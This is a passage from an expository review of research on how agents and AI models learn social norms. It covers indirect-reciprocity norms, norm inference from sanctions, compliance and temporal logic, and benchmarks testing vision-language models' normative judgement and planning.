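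Higher-order norms add little cooperation. Santos and colleagues simulated populations of 50 under the fourth-order norms, with errors in 1% of cases. They measured a norm's complexity as the number of terms in its shortest logical statement. Image scoring has a complexity of 1 ("the donor helped"), and stern judging has a complexity of 4 ("the donor helped and the recipient is good, or the donor refused and the recipient is bad"). Under stern judging, donors helped in more than 90% of interactions, and no norm of greater complexity did better. Only about 0.2% of fourth-order norms exceeded 90%, compared with about 2% of third-order norms when strategies were limited to third-order information.

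A designer who is free to choose a norm can therefore pick one that needs only two facts, but a newcomer must learn the norm its group already uses, which may be more demanding. A learner that sees acts without reputations cannot learn even stern judging.

Observers need more information when people act in groups. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied games in which each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool. To judge a player under a third-order norm, an observer must know how many of the other players have good reputations. That gives 12 situations for three players, and 4*n* for *n* players. Under the norms that best sustained cooperation among three players, a player should contribute if both of the others are good, but a good player should hold back if exactly one of them is bad. If a frame cuts off one player's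 badge, an observer may be unable to tell justified withholding from free riding.

It also matters which fact is missing. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, compared two gaps in the public record. In one model, observers miss some acts altogether, and a missed act leaves the donor's reputation as it was. Missing acts in this way doesn't change the conditions for stable cooperation. If observers see only half of all acts, an act is half as likely to affect the donor's reputation, but each reputation lasts twice as long on average, so the two effects cancel.

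In the other model, cooperation is harder to sustain because the donor and the observers sometimes don't know the recipient's reputation. If the reputation is known with probability *q*, and people help anyone whose reputation is unknown, a donor who refuses a good recipient risks losing future help only when others can see the resulting bad reputation. Even under the most favourable assessment rule, helping is in the donor's interest only if *bq* > *c*. With *q* = 0.5, the benefit must be more than twice the cost. These results are about sustaining a norm, but a similar difference applies to learning one. A learner that misses some acts has fewer examples, while one that sees every act but not the recipient's reputation may find each example ambiguous.

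### What a small sample cost one learning agent

In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, a work-in-progress paper from the Adaptive and Learning Agents workshop, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) restricted how many interactions an agent could observe. The agent acts as a governor rather than inferring a group's norm. At each step it chooses one of the 16 second-order norms for a population of 100, and it receives more reward when the population cooperates more.

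Each member of the population follows one of three strategies: always help, never help, or help only recipients with a good reputation. There are 5,151 possible mixes of these strategies, and the right norm may depend on the mix. The governor sees only a sample of *L* interactions, not the strategies themselves. Each interaction shows what the donor did and whether the recipient's reputation was good or bad. After the governor chooses a norm, at most one member changes strategy, either by imitating a more successful one or at random. The governor then receives a new sample.

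Pires and colleagues trained governors for two million steps with *L*, the number of interactions sampled per step, set to 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. They then tested the governors for 2,000 steps from every possible starting mix, measuring cooperation over the last 1,000. With one interaction per step, cooperation was about as low as when a program picked norms at random. It generally rose with *L*, although not at every increase. Governors with small samples tended to use the same norm across widely different populations, and they could sustain cooperation from only a narrow range of starting mixes. With 1,000 interactions this range was much larger, but some populations made up mostly of unconditional helpers and free riders still did no better.

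Even the governors with large samples did worse than a fixed choice of either image scoring or stern judging. Any governor could have ignored its observations and imposed stern judging at every step, so a shortage of information cannot fully explain the low scores, including those at *L* = 1. The training also failed to find this simple policy. Pires and colleagues point out that larger samples can make learning harder, because the governor then has to learn finer distinctions between populations. Training on several populations in parallel helped by giving the governor more varied experience.

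This experiment limited the number of examples, but each one included the recipient's reputation, which is all the context that a second-order norm uses. A learner that sees only one frame per example may have the opposite problem, with millions of examples that all lack the same fact.

### Identifiable rules and learnable rules

If a norm is identifiable, some classifier gives the right verdict in every case, but a learner still has to find that classifier from limited data. Suppose a learner sees all four facts that a fourth-order norm uses. The norm is then identifiable, but there are 65,536 candidates. Each clear verdict in a new situation halves that number, so the learner must see all 16 situations to narrow the candidates to one, unless it has another reason to prefer some rules, such as their simplicity.

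Some situations may arise too rarely for a newcomer to learn their rules by watching. In the three-player games of Wei and colleagues, the most successful norms agree on only 5 of the 12 verdicts. They can differ on what to do when several players are bad, partly because a cooperative group rarely faces such situations.

Missing cases can also suggest norms that don't exist. One learner built by Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan wrongly inferred that agents must not move when the river is more than 55% polluted. The other agents cleaned the river regularly, so it did not get that dirty and the learner never saw anyone move in those conditions.

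Sanctions add uncertainty because they are an imperfect guide to the verdict. Wynn and colleagues note that online communities often enforce their norms by removing or ignoring a post without explanation, so a learner has to guess which feature of the post caused the reaction. Groups may also leave many violations unpunished. Suppose a group punishes one violation in five and never punishes a lawful act. Even if every violation is clearly visible in the frame, a learner that minimises overall error will always predict no punishment, because most violations go unpunished. If it instead used the lower threshold that maximises balanced accuracy, it could separate violations from lawful acts perfectly with the same data.

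A learner may also receive the relevant facts and misuse them. Wei and colleagues examined how large language models judge players in group games. Richer information about reputations shifted the models towards withholding cooperation as a punishment, but the models did not follow the full principle that sustains cooperation.

### Rules about the act and rules about the cue

At the junction with the lamp, "do not go out of turn" is a rule about the act, while "do not go while the lamp shows the other car" is a rule about the cue. If the lamp were always right, the two rules would agree at every crossing, and no amount of data from that junction would distinguish them. If the lamp is right 90% of the time, they disagree at 10 crossings in 100. A classifier given only the frame can learn only the rule about the lamp, even if its training labels are based on the true order of arrival.

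The difference matters once people respond to enforcement. Drivers who know that fines depend on the lamp have a reason to tamper with it, just as a child who has stolen a cookie has a reason to wipe off the chocolate. In Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting game of Vinitsky and colleagues, a free rider could regain a worker's colour by replanting a single berry.

An authority sometimes adopts a rule about a cue because it cannot check the act itself. Alechina and colleagues give the example of a university that requires lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. Their method replaces a norm with one that the monitor can check perfectly and that nobody can break without also breaking the original. Among such substitutes, it picks the one that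 catches the most violations. On the ring road, the result is in effect a limit of 70 mph, so drivers at 70 escape a fine but nobody who keeps to 60 gets one.

A classifier trained on sanctions does not protect lawful drivers in this way, because its training rewards whatever predicts punishment best. Judging by the lamp would penalise some lawful drivers and miss some who went out of turn. Since the lamp never proves that a driver went out of turn, the only substitute rule that would protect every lawful driver is one that penalises nobody.

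Judging people by visible cues can also be unfair to whole groups. *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* (2026) warns that information about a group is usually coarser than information about its members, and that stereotypes may distort social judgment. Suppose a frame shows people's clothing but not their reputations, and people who dress a certain way have more often refused to help others. A classifier trained to reduce error will then judge individuals by what they wear, because clothing improves its predictions.

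An experimenter can find out which rule a classifier has learned by testing it on cases where the cue doesn't match the act. At the junction, these are crossings where the lamp is wrong, and the test is whether the classifier's outputs follow the lamp or the order of arrival. A classifier with a longer input window might follow the order of arrival, but one that receives only the final frame can use only the lamp.

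## Why are rules about order, timing and omission hard to learn?

A photograph of a customer leaving a restaurant looks the same whether or not the customer tipped the waiter a few minutes earlier. An unpaid debt is no easier to see, because the failure to pay does not happen at any particular moment or place. A learner with a longer input window can check for the missing payment, but it then has many more events to consider when it tries to explain a sanction.

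### An obligation with a deadline

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write the trigger, required outcome and deadline of an obligation as ⟨Pre, Post, τ⟩. If the trigger becomes true at step *t*, an agent violates the obligation when:

Post is false at every step from *t* + 1 to *t* + τ

In the simulated orchard, one rule requires a farmer to pay the cleaner, in apples, within the next 30 steps. If the obligation begins at step *t*, a farmer who has paid nothing by step *t* + 29 has not yet broken the rule. The violation occurs at step *t* + 30, when the farmer may be doing something ordinary, such as picking an apple.

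To be sure of a violation, an observer must see the trigger and all 30 steps that follow, unless it can rule out a payment in some other way. If it has a 5% chance of missing each step, independently of the others, it sees all 30 only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). Rules about order require less observation. At an all-way stop, an observer needs to know only which car arrived first and can ignore whatever happened in between.

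Checking a known obligation takes little memory. A monitor given the payment rule can start a counter at the trigger, stop it when the farmer pays, and discard everything else. A newcomer doesn't know which events should start or stop a counter, so it has to record much more until it learns the rule.

### The search for the cause of a sanction

Suppose a waiter shouts at a customer who is leaving. The customer has ordered, moved a chair, eaten, paid and walked to the door, and an observer cannot tell from the shout which of these was wrong. The waiter may instead be objecting to the sequence of two of these actions, or to something the customer failed to do.

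The number of possible explanations depends on the kinds of rule the learner considers. The table assumes 10 kinds of event and exactly one rule to find. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer that halves the number of possible explanations.

| Form of the rule | Number of candidates | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| One event, such as "do not shout" | 10 | 3.3 |
| "*a* before *b*", for two different events | 90 | 6.5 |
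| The same, with one of 20 possible deadlines | 1,800 | 10.8 |

If the customer did five of the 10 things, once each, then five of the 10 one-event prohibitions could explain the shout. A ban on any of 10 ordered pairs, out of 90, could also explain it. If the group may have obligations too, the shout could be a response to the customer not doing one of the other five things. There are 288,000 possible rules that link three events in order, with a separate deadline for each gap.

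A learner that only watches can't choose which cases it sees. If it could, the answers to 11 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to find the right rule among 1,800, which a computer can easily list. To tell a deadline of 19 steps from one of 20, a watching learner must see somebody act on exactly the 20th step and see whether the group objects. People's routines make this harder. If customers always pay just before they leave, every sanction that follows a payment also follows a departure, and watching more customers doesn't show which one prompted the sanction.

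### Mining the events before a sanction

An observer can narrow the search by looking for events that keep occurring shortly before sanctions. Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, used this approach in a simulated park where agents eat, drop litter and move around. Whenever an observer sees a sanction, its algorithm extracts the last few events between the two agents involved. It then counts how often each event or sequence appears in these extracts and keeps those above a chosen threshold.

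In a worked example with ten sanctions and an input window of three events, eating, littering, and the sequence "eat, then litter" all come before every sanction, while moving comes before only four. With the threshold at 50%, the algorithm keeps four candidates, including "litter, then eat". At 100%, it still keeps the three that come before every sanction.

The same three candidates survived the strictest threshold in a simulation of 100 agents, where four punishers objected only to littering. Mining had produced only a short list, so the observer asked another agent whether a candidate was really a norm. In one comparison, every agent had identified the norm by iteration 7 if it could ask any agent that knew the norm, and by iteration 91 if it could ask only punishers.

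The algorithm does not rule out eating as a violation because it examines only what happens before sanctions. It could do so by also looking at agents who ate and went unpunished. This comparison is essential for learning obligations because the omitted act does not appear in the events before a sanction. Suppose waiters scold customers who order, eat, pay and leave, but not those who also tip before leaving. A learner can find the sequence shared by the scolded customers, then search the other customers' records for the same sequence with an added event. That event, tipping, is a candidate obligation.

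Comparing punished customers with unpunished ones can reveal a tipping rule only if the learner records tips as events. Most of the unpunished customers must also have tipped, because if waiters often ignore a missing tip, that group will include many people who didn't leave one. Finally, the input window must reach back far enough to include the event that triggers the rule.

Agents that rely on sanctions can also lose a norm when the punishers leave. In a second experiment by Savarimuthu and colleagues, the punishers moved between four societies. After both punishers had left one society, its agents lost the norms against eating and littering within about 100 iterations. Some agents had rechecked the norms and found no sanctions to support them, and newcomers had replaced others who moved away.

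### Learning from agents that comply

Oren and Meneguzzi infer norms without sanctions, as in their example of travellers who avoid London. The observer has a library of plans that all agents share, and it uses each sequence of actions to work out which plan an agent is following.

The observer starts by treating everything as a possible obligation. After each journey to Paris, it rules out as obligations whatever the traveller did not do on the way, and marks everything the traveller did as permitted. It then generates the other plans that would have reached Paris. Any step in them that the traveller avoided becomes a possible prohibition, unless the observer has already marked it as permitted.

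With few journeys to learn from, this procedure infers many false obligations. If the first five travellers all change planes in Amsterdam, changing there looks compulsory. If no other route exists, further journeys will never correct the mistake. An agent may also prefer one plan because it is cheaper, and the basic method cannot tell this preference from obedience to a norm. The procedure can also infer a false prohibition on visiting a place if nobody goes there because a real prohibition bans travel on the only roads to it. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this mistake harmless, because an agent that obeys the real norm couldn't reach the place anyway.

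Violations cause a more serious problem, because in the basic method a single customer who leaves without tipping permanently removes tipping from the list of obligations. An extended version counts the cases for and against each norm and keeps the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Oren and Meneguzzi report no measurements for either version. They mention only an unpublished test in which a simpler implementation correctly identified the norms of a road network when every driver complied.

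Their norms have no numerical deadlines. Each norm applies during a task, such as a trip or a restaurant visit, and the end of the task acts as the deadline. This is enough for "tip before you leave" but not for "pay within 30 steps".

Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *A Bayesian approach to norm identification*, combined both sources of evidence. Their learner starts with candidate norms written in a language its designers fix in advance. In *A Bayesian approach to learning norms from observation in multi-agent systems*, a talk about this work, Cranefield explains that the learner weighs the candidates by the sanctions it observes and by reasoning about the agents' goals. A sanction can therefore support a norm, but so can an inconvenient detour, even when nobody is punished. Cranefield and colleagues report that their method needed fewer observations than earlier ones. A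 Bayesian learner can also lower its confidence in a norm after a violation without discarding the norm.

### Inferring rules in temporal logic

A more general approach is to let the learner build its own rules in a formal language. Linear temporal logic is a standard language for statements about sequences of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X *p* | *p* is true at the next step |
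| F *p* | *p* is true now or at some later step |
| G *p* | *p* is true now and at every later step |
| *p* U *q* | *p* stays true until *q* is true |

Rules about order are short in this language, but deadlines are long because it has no numbers. A duty to pay within three steps can be written as G(due → X(paid ∨ X(paid ∨ X paid))), where ∨ means "or". That takes 11 symbols, not counting brackets, and a deadline of 30 steps written the same way takes 92. Signal temporal logic, a related language, has numbers built in, but a learner must still find the right number.

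Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, inferred temporal logic formulas from behaviour alone, without sanctions. A formula that is always true would fit any behaviour, so they looked for formulas that an agent satisfies better than it would by acting at random. They measured a violation by how many steps one would have to delete from the record to make the formula true, with later steps counting for less. Their genetic algorithm combined and mutated formulas over 50 generations, favouring those that explained the behaviour well with few symbols.

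In one test, a vacuum-cleaning robot with a small battery had a rule to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. Kasenberg and Scheutz gave the program three ten-step demonstrations, which were identical because the robot's world had no randomness. In each, the robot removed four of the five units of dirt and stopped twice to recharge. In all 20 runs, the program failed to return the true formula and instead produced two simpler ones, "the room is always clean" and "at every step, the room is clean then or later".

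The program generated the true formula but rejected it because the second of these simpler formulas was shorter and scored better. Kasenberg and Scheutz argue that the simpler formulas may even be better descriptions, since they lead to the same behaviour. The result is still a concern for norm learning, because two rules that lead to the same behaviour in one room may require different behaviour in another. The program was also slow, taking about nine hours per run with the more elaborate of two scoring methods, even though this world has only 77 states and five actions.

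Labelled examples of both compliant and non-compliant behaviour give the learner more information. Raha, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, describe a robot that collects waste from an office and empties it into a container. In the good sequence, the robot visits the office at step 5 and the container at step 7. In the bad one, it visits the container at step 5 and the office at step 7. The robot is in the hallway at all other steps, so both sequences contain the same kinds of frame. The formula F(office ∧ F X container), where ∧ means "and", correctly separates the two because it requires the robot to visit the office and later the container.

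Other formulas also separate good sequences from bad ones. "Be in the office at step 5" needs only five symbols, one fewer than the rule about order. A learner that always prefers the shortest formula would therefore choose a coincidence of timing over the intended rule. A good sequence in which the robot reached the office at a different step would correct this mistake, so varied examples can matter more than a preference for simplicity.

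Finding the shortest formula is also computationally hard. *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* (2023) poses it as a yes-or-no question: given some good and bad sequences and a maximum size, is there a formula within that size that all the good ones satisfy and all the bad ones violate? The question is NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed formula, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. In *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024) extended the analysis to other temporal logics and proved the problem NP-complete for three logics when a formula may contain any number of operators that join two parts, such as "and" or "until".

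Learning state machines instead of formulas would not avoid the difficulty. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (2023) recounts that finding the smallest machine that fits a set of examples is also NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no fast method can even guarantee a machine whose size is within a polynomial factor of the smallest.

These results concern the worst case, and many everyday norms are short. But Raha and colleagues estimate that each extra symbol multiplies the number of formulas to search by about seven, even if the formulas can refer to only one basic fact. Their algorithm searches for simple rules about order, combines them, and improves its answer for as long as it runs, without requiring the shortest formula. It found formulas about ten times as large as earlier methods could. It can also tolerate a set share of wrongly labelled examples, as a learner that relies on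 sanctions would need to.

### Bayesian rule induction in the orchard

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoided the open-ended search by giving their learner a list of 68 possible norms, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. Even this list allows 2⁶⁸ combinations of norms, too many to consider one by one. The learner therefore keeps a separate probability for each norm *ν* and updates it whenever another agent acts:

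new *P*(*ν*) ∝ π(*a* | *h*, *s*, *ν*) × old *P*(*ν*)

Here π is the probability that an agent would take action *a* in state *s* after history *h* if *ν* were the only norm. To estimate it, the learner plans from the other agent's position. It calculates the value *Q* of each action, which combines the expected rewards with the penalty for breaking the norm, and assumes that agents choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(*Q*). Breaking the norm lowers an action's value and so makes it less likely, which means that seeing such an action is evidence against the norm. Seeing an agent pass up an easily reached apple for no selfish reason is evidence in favour.

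The learner gives each norm a starting probability of 5% and adopts it when the probability reaches 95%, so the odds must rise from 1:19 to 19:1, a factor of 361. If each action is three times as likely with the norm as without it, six actions are enough. If each is only 10% more likely, it takes 62. Ordinary behaviour provides some evidence at almost every step, so the learner doesn't need to wait for a sanction. But an obligation provides little evidence until something triggers it.

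The learner assumes that all the other agents follow the same norms and are certain of them. This lets it pool its observations of different agents without working out what each one believes. The assumption is false when the others are newcomers too, and it would also mislead a learner in a group whose members disagree about the norms.

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents (a cleaner, a farmer and an "egalitarian") for 300 steps. The experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three obligations. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran each condition 13 times. They measured recall (the share of real norms that the learner adopted) and precision (the share of adopted norms that were real).

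| Steps observed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 150 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 225 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

By the end, the learner had adopted about four of the five real norms and roughly nine others. Some of the extra norms follow from real ones. For example, an agent that must clean the river when it is more than 30% polluted must also clean it at 40%. The learner updates each norm as if it were the only one, so evidence already explained by the first rule still counts toward the second. Other extra norms covered situations that never arose, like the supposed ban on moving beside a very dirty river.

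The farmer's duty to pay was the hardest norm to learn. After 300 steps, the learner's average confidence in it was only 0.4. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that the rule was hard to obey, because the farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples. The learner often concluded that there was no such rule. To avoid this mistake, it would need to distinguish a farmer who is trying to pay from one who has no duty to.

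Obligations also did worse when agents had to pass norms on. In another experiment, six agents lived for a fixed number of steps, and a newcomer replaced each one that died. A lifespan of 50 steps was enough to preserve the prohibition on eating too many apples. Even 600 steps did not reliably preserve obligations, and the group eventually forgot all its original ones. This was partly because each obligation applied to a single role, so a newcomer often had only one agent to learn it from. The agents also decided afresh every ten steps which uncertain norms to follow, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through, which left others with less evidence that it existed.

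Three newcomers who started without established norms still converged on a shared set, without sanctions. Many of the norms were useless, such as not moving while facing east. Only one of the ten norms that emerged most often was an obligation, although the learners had more obligations than prohibitions to choose from.

### Comparison with learning from sanctions

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that their learner needs orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas Vinitsky and colleagues trained their classifiers for 50 or 100 million steps. But the two studies used different games. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had to learn from pixels how to move, eat and punish while their group was still forming its norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner already knew how to plan and joined a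 group with settled norms.

The agent was also designed to favor compliance, with an internal penalty for breaking any norm it had inferred. The experiment therefore didn't need sanctions, either as evidence that a norm exists or as a reason to obey it. The agent's planning also takes more computation at each step than running a trained network.

The learner had other advantages that a robot with a camera would lack. It observed every state and every action, and it had a reasonably accurate model of the orchard and of the other agents. It also had a ready-made vocabulary, with terms for the river's pollution, the owner of each square and the role of each agent.

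That vocabulary includes the passage of time. Fifteen of the 68 candidates are duties to pay, each with a condition such as "more than 10 steps since you last paid anyone". The learner is given the number of steps since the last payment as a variable. Like the grey colour in the CNM's games, this variable records in the present state something that an agent has failed to do. A robot would have to recognise payments, remember when it saw them and decide that the time between them was worth tracking. The experiment therefore shows that a learner can choose among deadlines when it is given the elapsed time, but not that it can discover for itself which intervals to track.

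Designers of newer systems also have to supply such descriptions. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) pairs a reinforcement learner with advisers that reason about explicit norms. Alcaraz notes that users often have to write these norms by hand, and that listing the exceptions to each one may be even harder. The thesis therefore adds an algorithm that extracts possible reasons for setting a norm aside in a particular situation.

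## Why does the same visible act break a rule in one setting and not in another?

Many exceptions to a norm depend on the setting, meaning the place, roles, ownership and culture that determine which norm applies. Singing is welcome at a party but not in a library. A man who takes a coat from a rack may be collecting his own or stealing someone else's. Some parts of the setting usually appear in an image, while others depend on earlier events or on things that only members of the group know.

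### Which parts of the setting are visible

Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. They asked how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as singing, flirting and eating, would be in ten situations, such as on a bus or at a funeral. People rated a behaviour as less appropriate in situations where it seemed inconsiderate or senseless. A camera captures place better than it captures other parts of the setting. A bus or library is usually easy to recognise, but a job interview can look like any other meeting.

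Culture is harder to see, because a shop sign may reveal the country, but people from several cultures can share a street. A learner also cannot adapt to a new society just by becoming stricter or more lenient about everything. Eriksson and colleagues found that societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people find vulgar, but less permissive about behaviour that has bad consequences in a particular situation. Norms also change, so a model that learned from old text or images may be out of date. In 26 societies with data from 20 years earlier, norms had become more permissive overall but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

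Whether an act breaks a rule also depends on the relationship between the people involved. *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who could easily feed a hungry person but doesn't. People would blame a mother who did this to her child, but usually not a restaurant owner who did it to a non-paying customer. In the study, 423 Americans rated what different relationships should provide, such as care or a chain of authority. Another 1,320 each judged how wrong 12 everyday acts would be in one of ten relationships. The first group's expectations predicted these judgements much better than the unusualness of the acts did. Social closeness did not significantly predict them. An image may show that two people are close, but without a uniform or a similar clue it may not show that one is the other's boss.

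Ownership often depends on how somebody came to have an object. According to *Who Is the Rightful Owner?* (2018), adults and preschoolers tend to think that an unowned object belongs to whoever had it first. Two-year-olds can also identify an owner from a spoken claim. *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic* describes a study in which adults judged who owned an object after a second person had altered it. They thought it still belonged to the original owner if the second person had only been keeping it, but that it belonged to the second person if the owner had lost it and the second person had found it. A photograph of the second person holding the altered object would look the same in both cases.

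### Missing facts and overlooked facts

A learner can misjudge the setting in two ways. The deciding fact may be missing from the image, as with the altered object, in which case the learner cannot identify the norm without more evidence. Or the fact may be visible but the learner does not see that it matters, as when a robot recognises a queue and still goes straight to the counter.

*MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) looked for this second kind of failure in vision-language models. It paired 8,444 images with 21,977 written descriptions of actions. People rated how acceptable each action was and reported whether they had relied on the text, the image or both. In one example, someone accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. The text sounds risky, but the image shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in public, in daylight. People rated the action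 neutral. For 82% of the actions, people relied at least partly on the image.

Park and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and three smaller open models to explain their ratings. In cases where people had relied on the image, 54% to 79% of each model's explanations did not depend on it. The models often described the picture and then judged the action from the text alone. Claude Opus 4.7 did this most often, although it almost never invented visual details. These percentages are uncertain because they come from an automated checker that agreed with human annotators on only 71.5% of a sample. But a more direct test supports the finding. When the researchers replaced the image with a grey patch, a model often kept its rating even if its explanation had seemed to rely on the image.

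The models were also poor at comparing actions that shared an image. When people's average ratings of two actions differed by at least one point on a five-point scale, the models ordered them correctly 53% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual annotators agreed with the other annotators' ordering 71.8% of the time, so human disagreement explains only part of the models' difficulty.

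### Norms that a picture can show

*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada et al., 2026) tested whether models can judge behaviour by the customs of a particular country. To find customs that a single image can show, the researchers collected 7,463 norms from three text benchmarks and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, score each one from 0 to 10 for how well an image could depict it. GPT-4o considered how clearly the norm would appear, how easily a viewer could tell compliance from violation, how little extra explanation the viewer would need, and whether a single moment could capture the norm. The researchers dropped norms that scored below 7.

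Norms such as "remain humble" fail this test because they concern attitudes, and the norm of using honorific titles for elders fails because the titles are spoken. The filter also removed a custom in which the bride's family gives a Japanese tea set, because an image can show the tea set but not which family gave it.

Yerukola and colleagues do not report how many norms passed the filter. The final benchmark contains 1,140 distinct norms, and merging duplicates after the filter roughly halved the set, so about 2,300 or more must have passed. Later checks on image quality and annotator agreement may have removed others. Because of the filter, even a perfect score on this benchmark would not show that a model could judge most of a group's norms from images.

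The benchmark has 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. Most of the images are computer-generated, and 7.2% of the pairs come from existing images found online. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with koi. A plate with four koi is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while a plate with three is neutral. Three annotators from the relevant country judged each pair, and the researchers kept a pair only if a majority agreed on the labels.

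A model sees one image at a time, is told the country, and must label the behaviour as culturally meaningful, inappropriate or neutral. It scores a point only if it labels both images in a pair correctly, so it cannot do well just by linking a type of scene with a label, for example by calling every Japanese gift meaningful. Labelling every image meaningful would be right for 39% of the images but for none of the pairs, because the two images in a pair always have different labels. PaliGemma 2 3B, a small model, got these same scores. Random guessing would get about 11% of pairs right.

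### What descriptions and training change

Yerukola and colleagues tested 21 models, then repeated the test with a written description beside each image, and again with the description alone. The descriptions were the prompts the researchers had used to generate or find the images, such as one describing chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice. The table shows the percentage of pairs that models labelled correctly.

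| Model | Image | Image and description | Description alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3 | 32.7 | 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 23.0 | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 37.8 | 45.3 |
| Average of 12 leading models | 18.5 | 27.5 | 32.4 |

The models did better with descriptions, so some of their errors came from misreading the images. But even the best model got fewer than half the pairs right when given the facts in words. Yerukola and colleagues conclude that cultural judgement is a bigger obstacle than perception, although they caution that these tests do not cleanly separate the two.

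One reason for caution is that a description includes only some details. It mentions the chopsticks and the rice but not the curtains, so the model doesn't have to identify which detail matters. This may be why most models did better with the description alone than with the description and image together. Yerukola and colleagues suggest instead that models have had little training that connects cultural images with words, so the image acts as noise, which would also fit the scores.

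The scoring is also stricter than a test of whether someone broke a norm. In 64% of the pairs, one image shows a meaningful custom and the other something neutral, so neither shows a violation. A model fails such a pair if it confuses "meaningful" with "neutral", even if it never mistakes acceptable behaviour for a violation. The results for inappropriate behaviour alone are more relevant to norm learning, and most of them are poor. On the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, Gemini 3 Flash reached 53.8 for inappropriate images and GPT-5.2 only 17.9.

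Yerukola and colleagues also built a training set of about 64,000 generated images, each with an explanation of what it shows and why that matters in the relevant country. They tried to exclude every norm that appears in the benchmark. After training on this set, the score of the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL rose from 14.9% to 27.7% of pairs, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 19.6% to 26.7%. Both then scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash. The smaller model's gains were largest for southern Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, while its score for Argentina fell by 11.5 points.

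In another experiment, Yerukola and colleagues trained the models on the benchmark's own norms, using new images and a smaller training set of 32,000. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.9%, compared with 23.2% after the same amount of training on other norms, and the larger model scored 26.7%, compared with 24.5%. The gains should have been much larger if the models mainly lacked knowledge of particular customs. The training may have been too light to teach the customs. If it did teach them, the models still had trouble applying the norms to images.

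### Planning without a reminder

In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models to plan actions rather than judge them. Their benchmark has 550 simulated first-person scenes, 50 for each of 11 everyday tasks. In each scene, the model is given an ordinary goal that it can reach with or without breaking a norm the instructions do not mention. For example, the model is told to go to a bin across the road, and it can either use a marked crossing that is in view or walk straight into the traffic lane.

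Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro as planners. Without guidance, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%, and they did both in 20.3%. In almost half of these trials, they reached the goal but broke the norm.

The planners did worst at duties that remain after the goal is reached. They never returned a mop to its place after cleaning the floor or washed a bowl after eating from it. A planner determines when its task is finished, so it can stop before carrying out these duties. When the instructions stated the rule, compliance rose to 50.0% for the mop and 42.7% for the bowl.

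The researchers varied the guidance while keeping the scene and goal the same. In the bin example, the general reminder was to follow traffic rules, and the specific rule was to use the crossing. They also tested three other kinds of help, but only with Gemini 3 Pro. The first was a human-written description of the relevant parts of the scene, such as a visible crossing between the agent and the bin. The second was five norms retrieved from NormBank, a collection of more than 150,000 entries. The third was a hint from NormPredictor, a small vision-language model that Zhao and colleagues trained to identify the relevant norm. The table gives percentages.

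| Guidance | Norm followed (average of three planners) | Norm followed (Gemini 3 Pro) | Goal reached (Gemini 3 Pro) | Both (Gemini 3 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 21.6 | 77.6 | 19.5 |
| Norm category | 43.9 | 43.5 | 78.9 | 43.5 |
| Specific rule | 63.8 | 70.4 | 74.9 | 59.6 |
| Scene description | Not tested | 67.1 | 67.5 | 50.2 |
| Retrieved norms | Not tested | 24.5 | 83.6 | 23.1 |
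| Generated hint | Not tested | 50.2 | 74.2 | 46.0 |

A description of the scene helped the planners almost as much as the rule itself, while the retrieved norms hardly helped. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the planners mainly struggle to pick out the evidence that makes a norm relevant, and that more general knowledge of norms would help less.

However, the descriptions supplied facts about ownership that may not be visible, and sometimes part of the judgement as well. In the task about private rooms, the planner read that the object was in someone else's bedroom and that it should consider whether to enter. In another task, it read that a drink appeared to be part of someone's personal belongings. The weak result for retrieved norms is also hard to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues did not check whether the five norms were relevant to the scene. A relevant norm clearly helps, since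 stating the specific rule produced the highest compliance.

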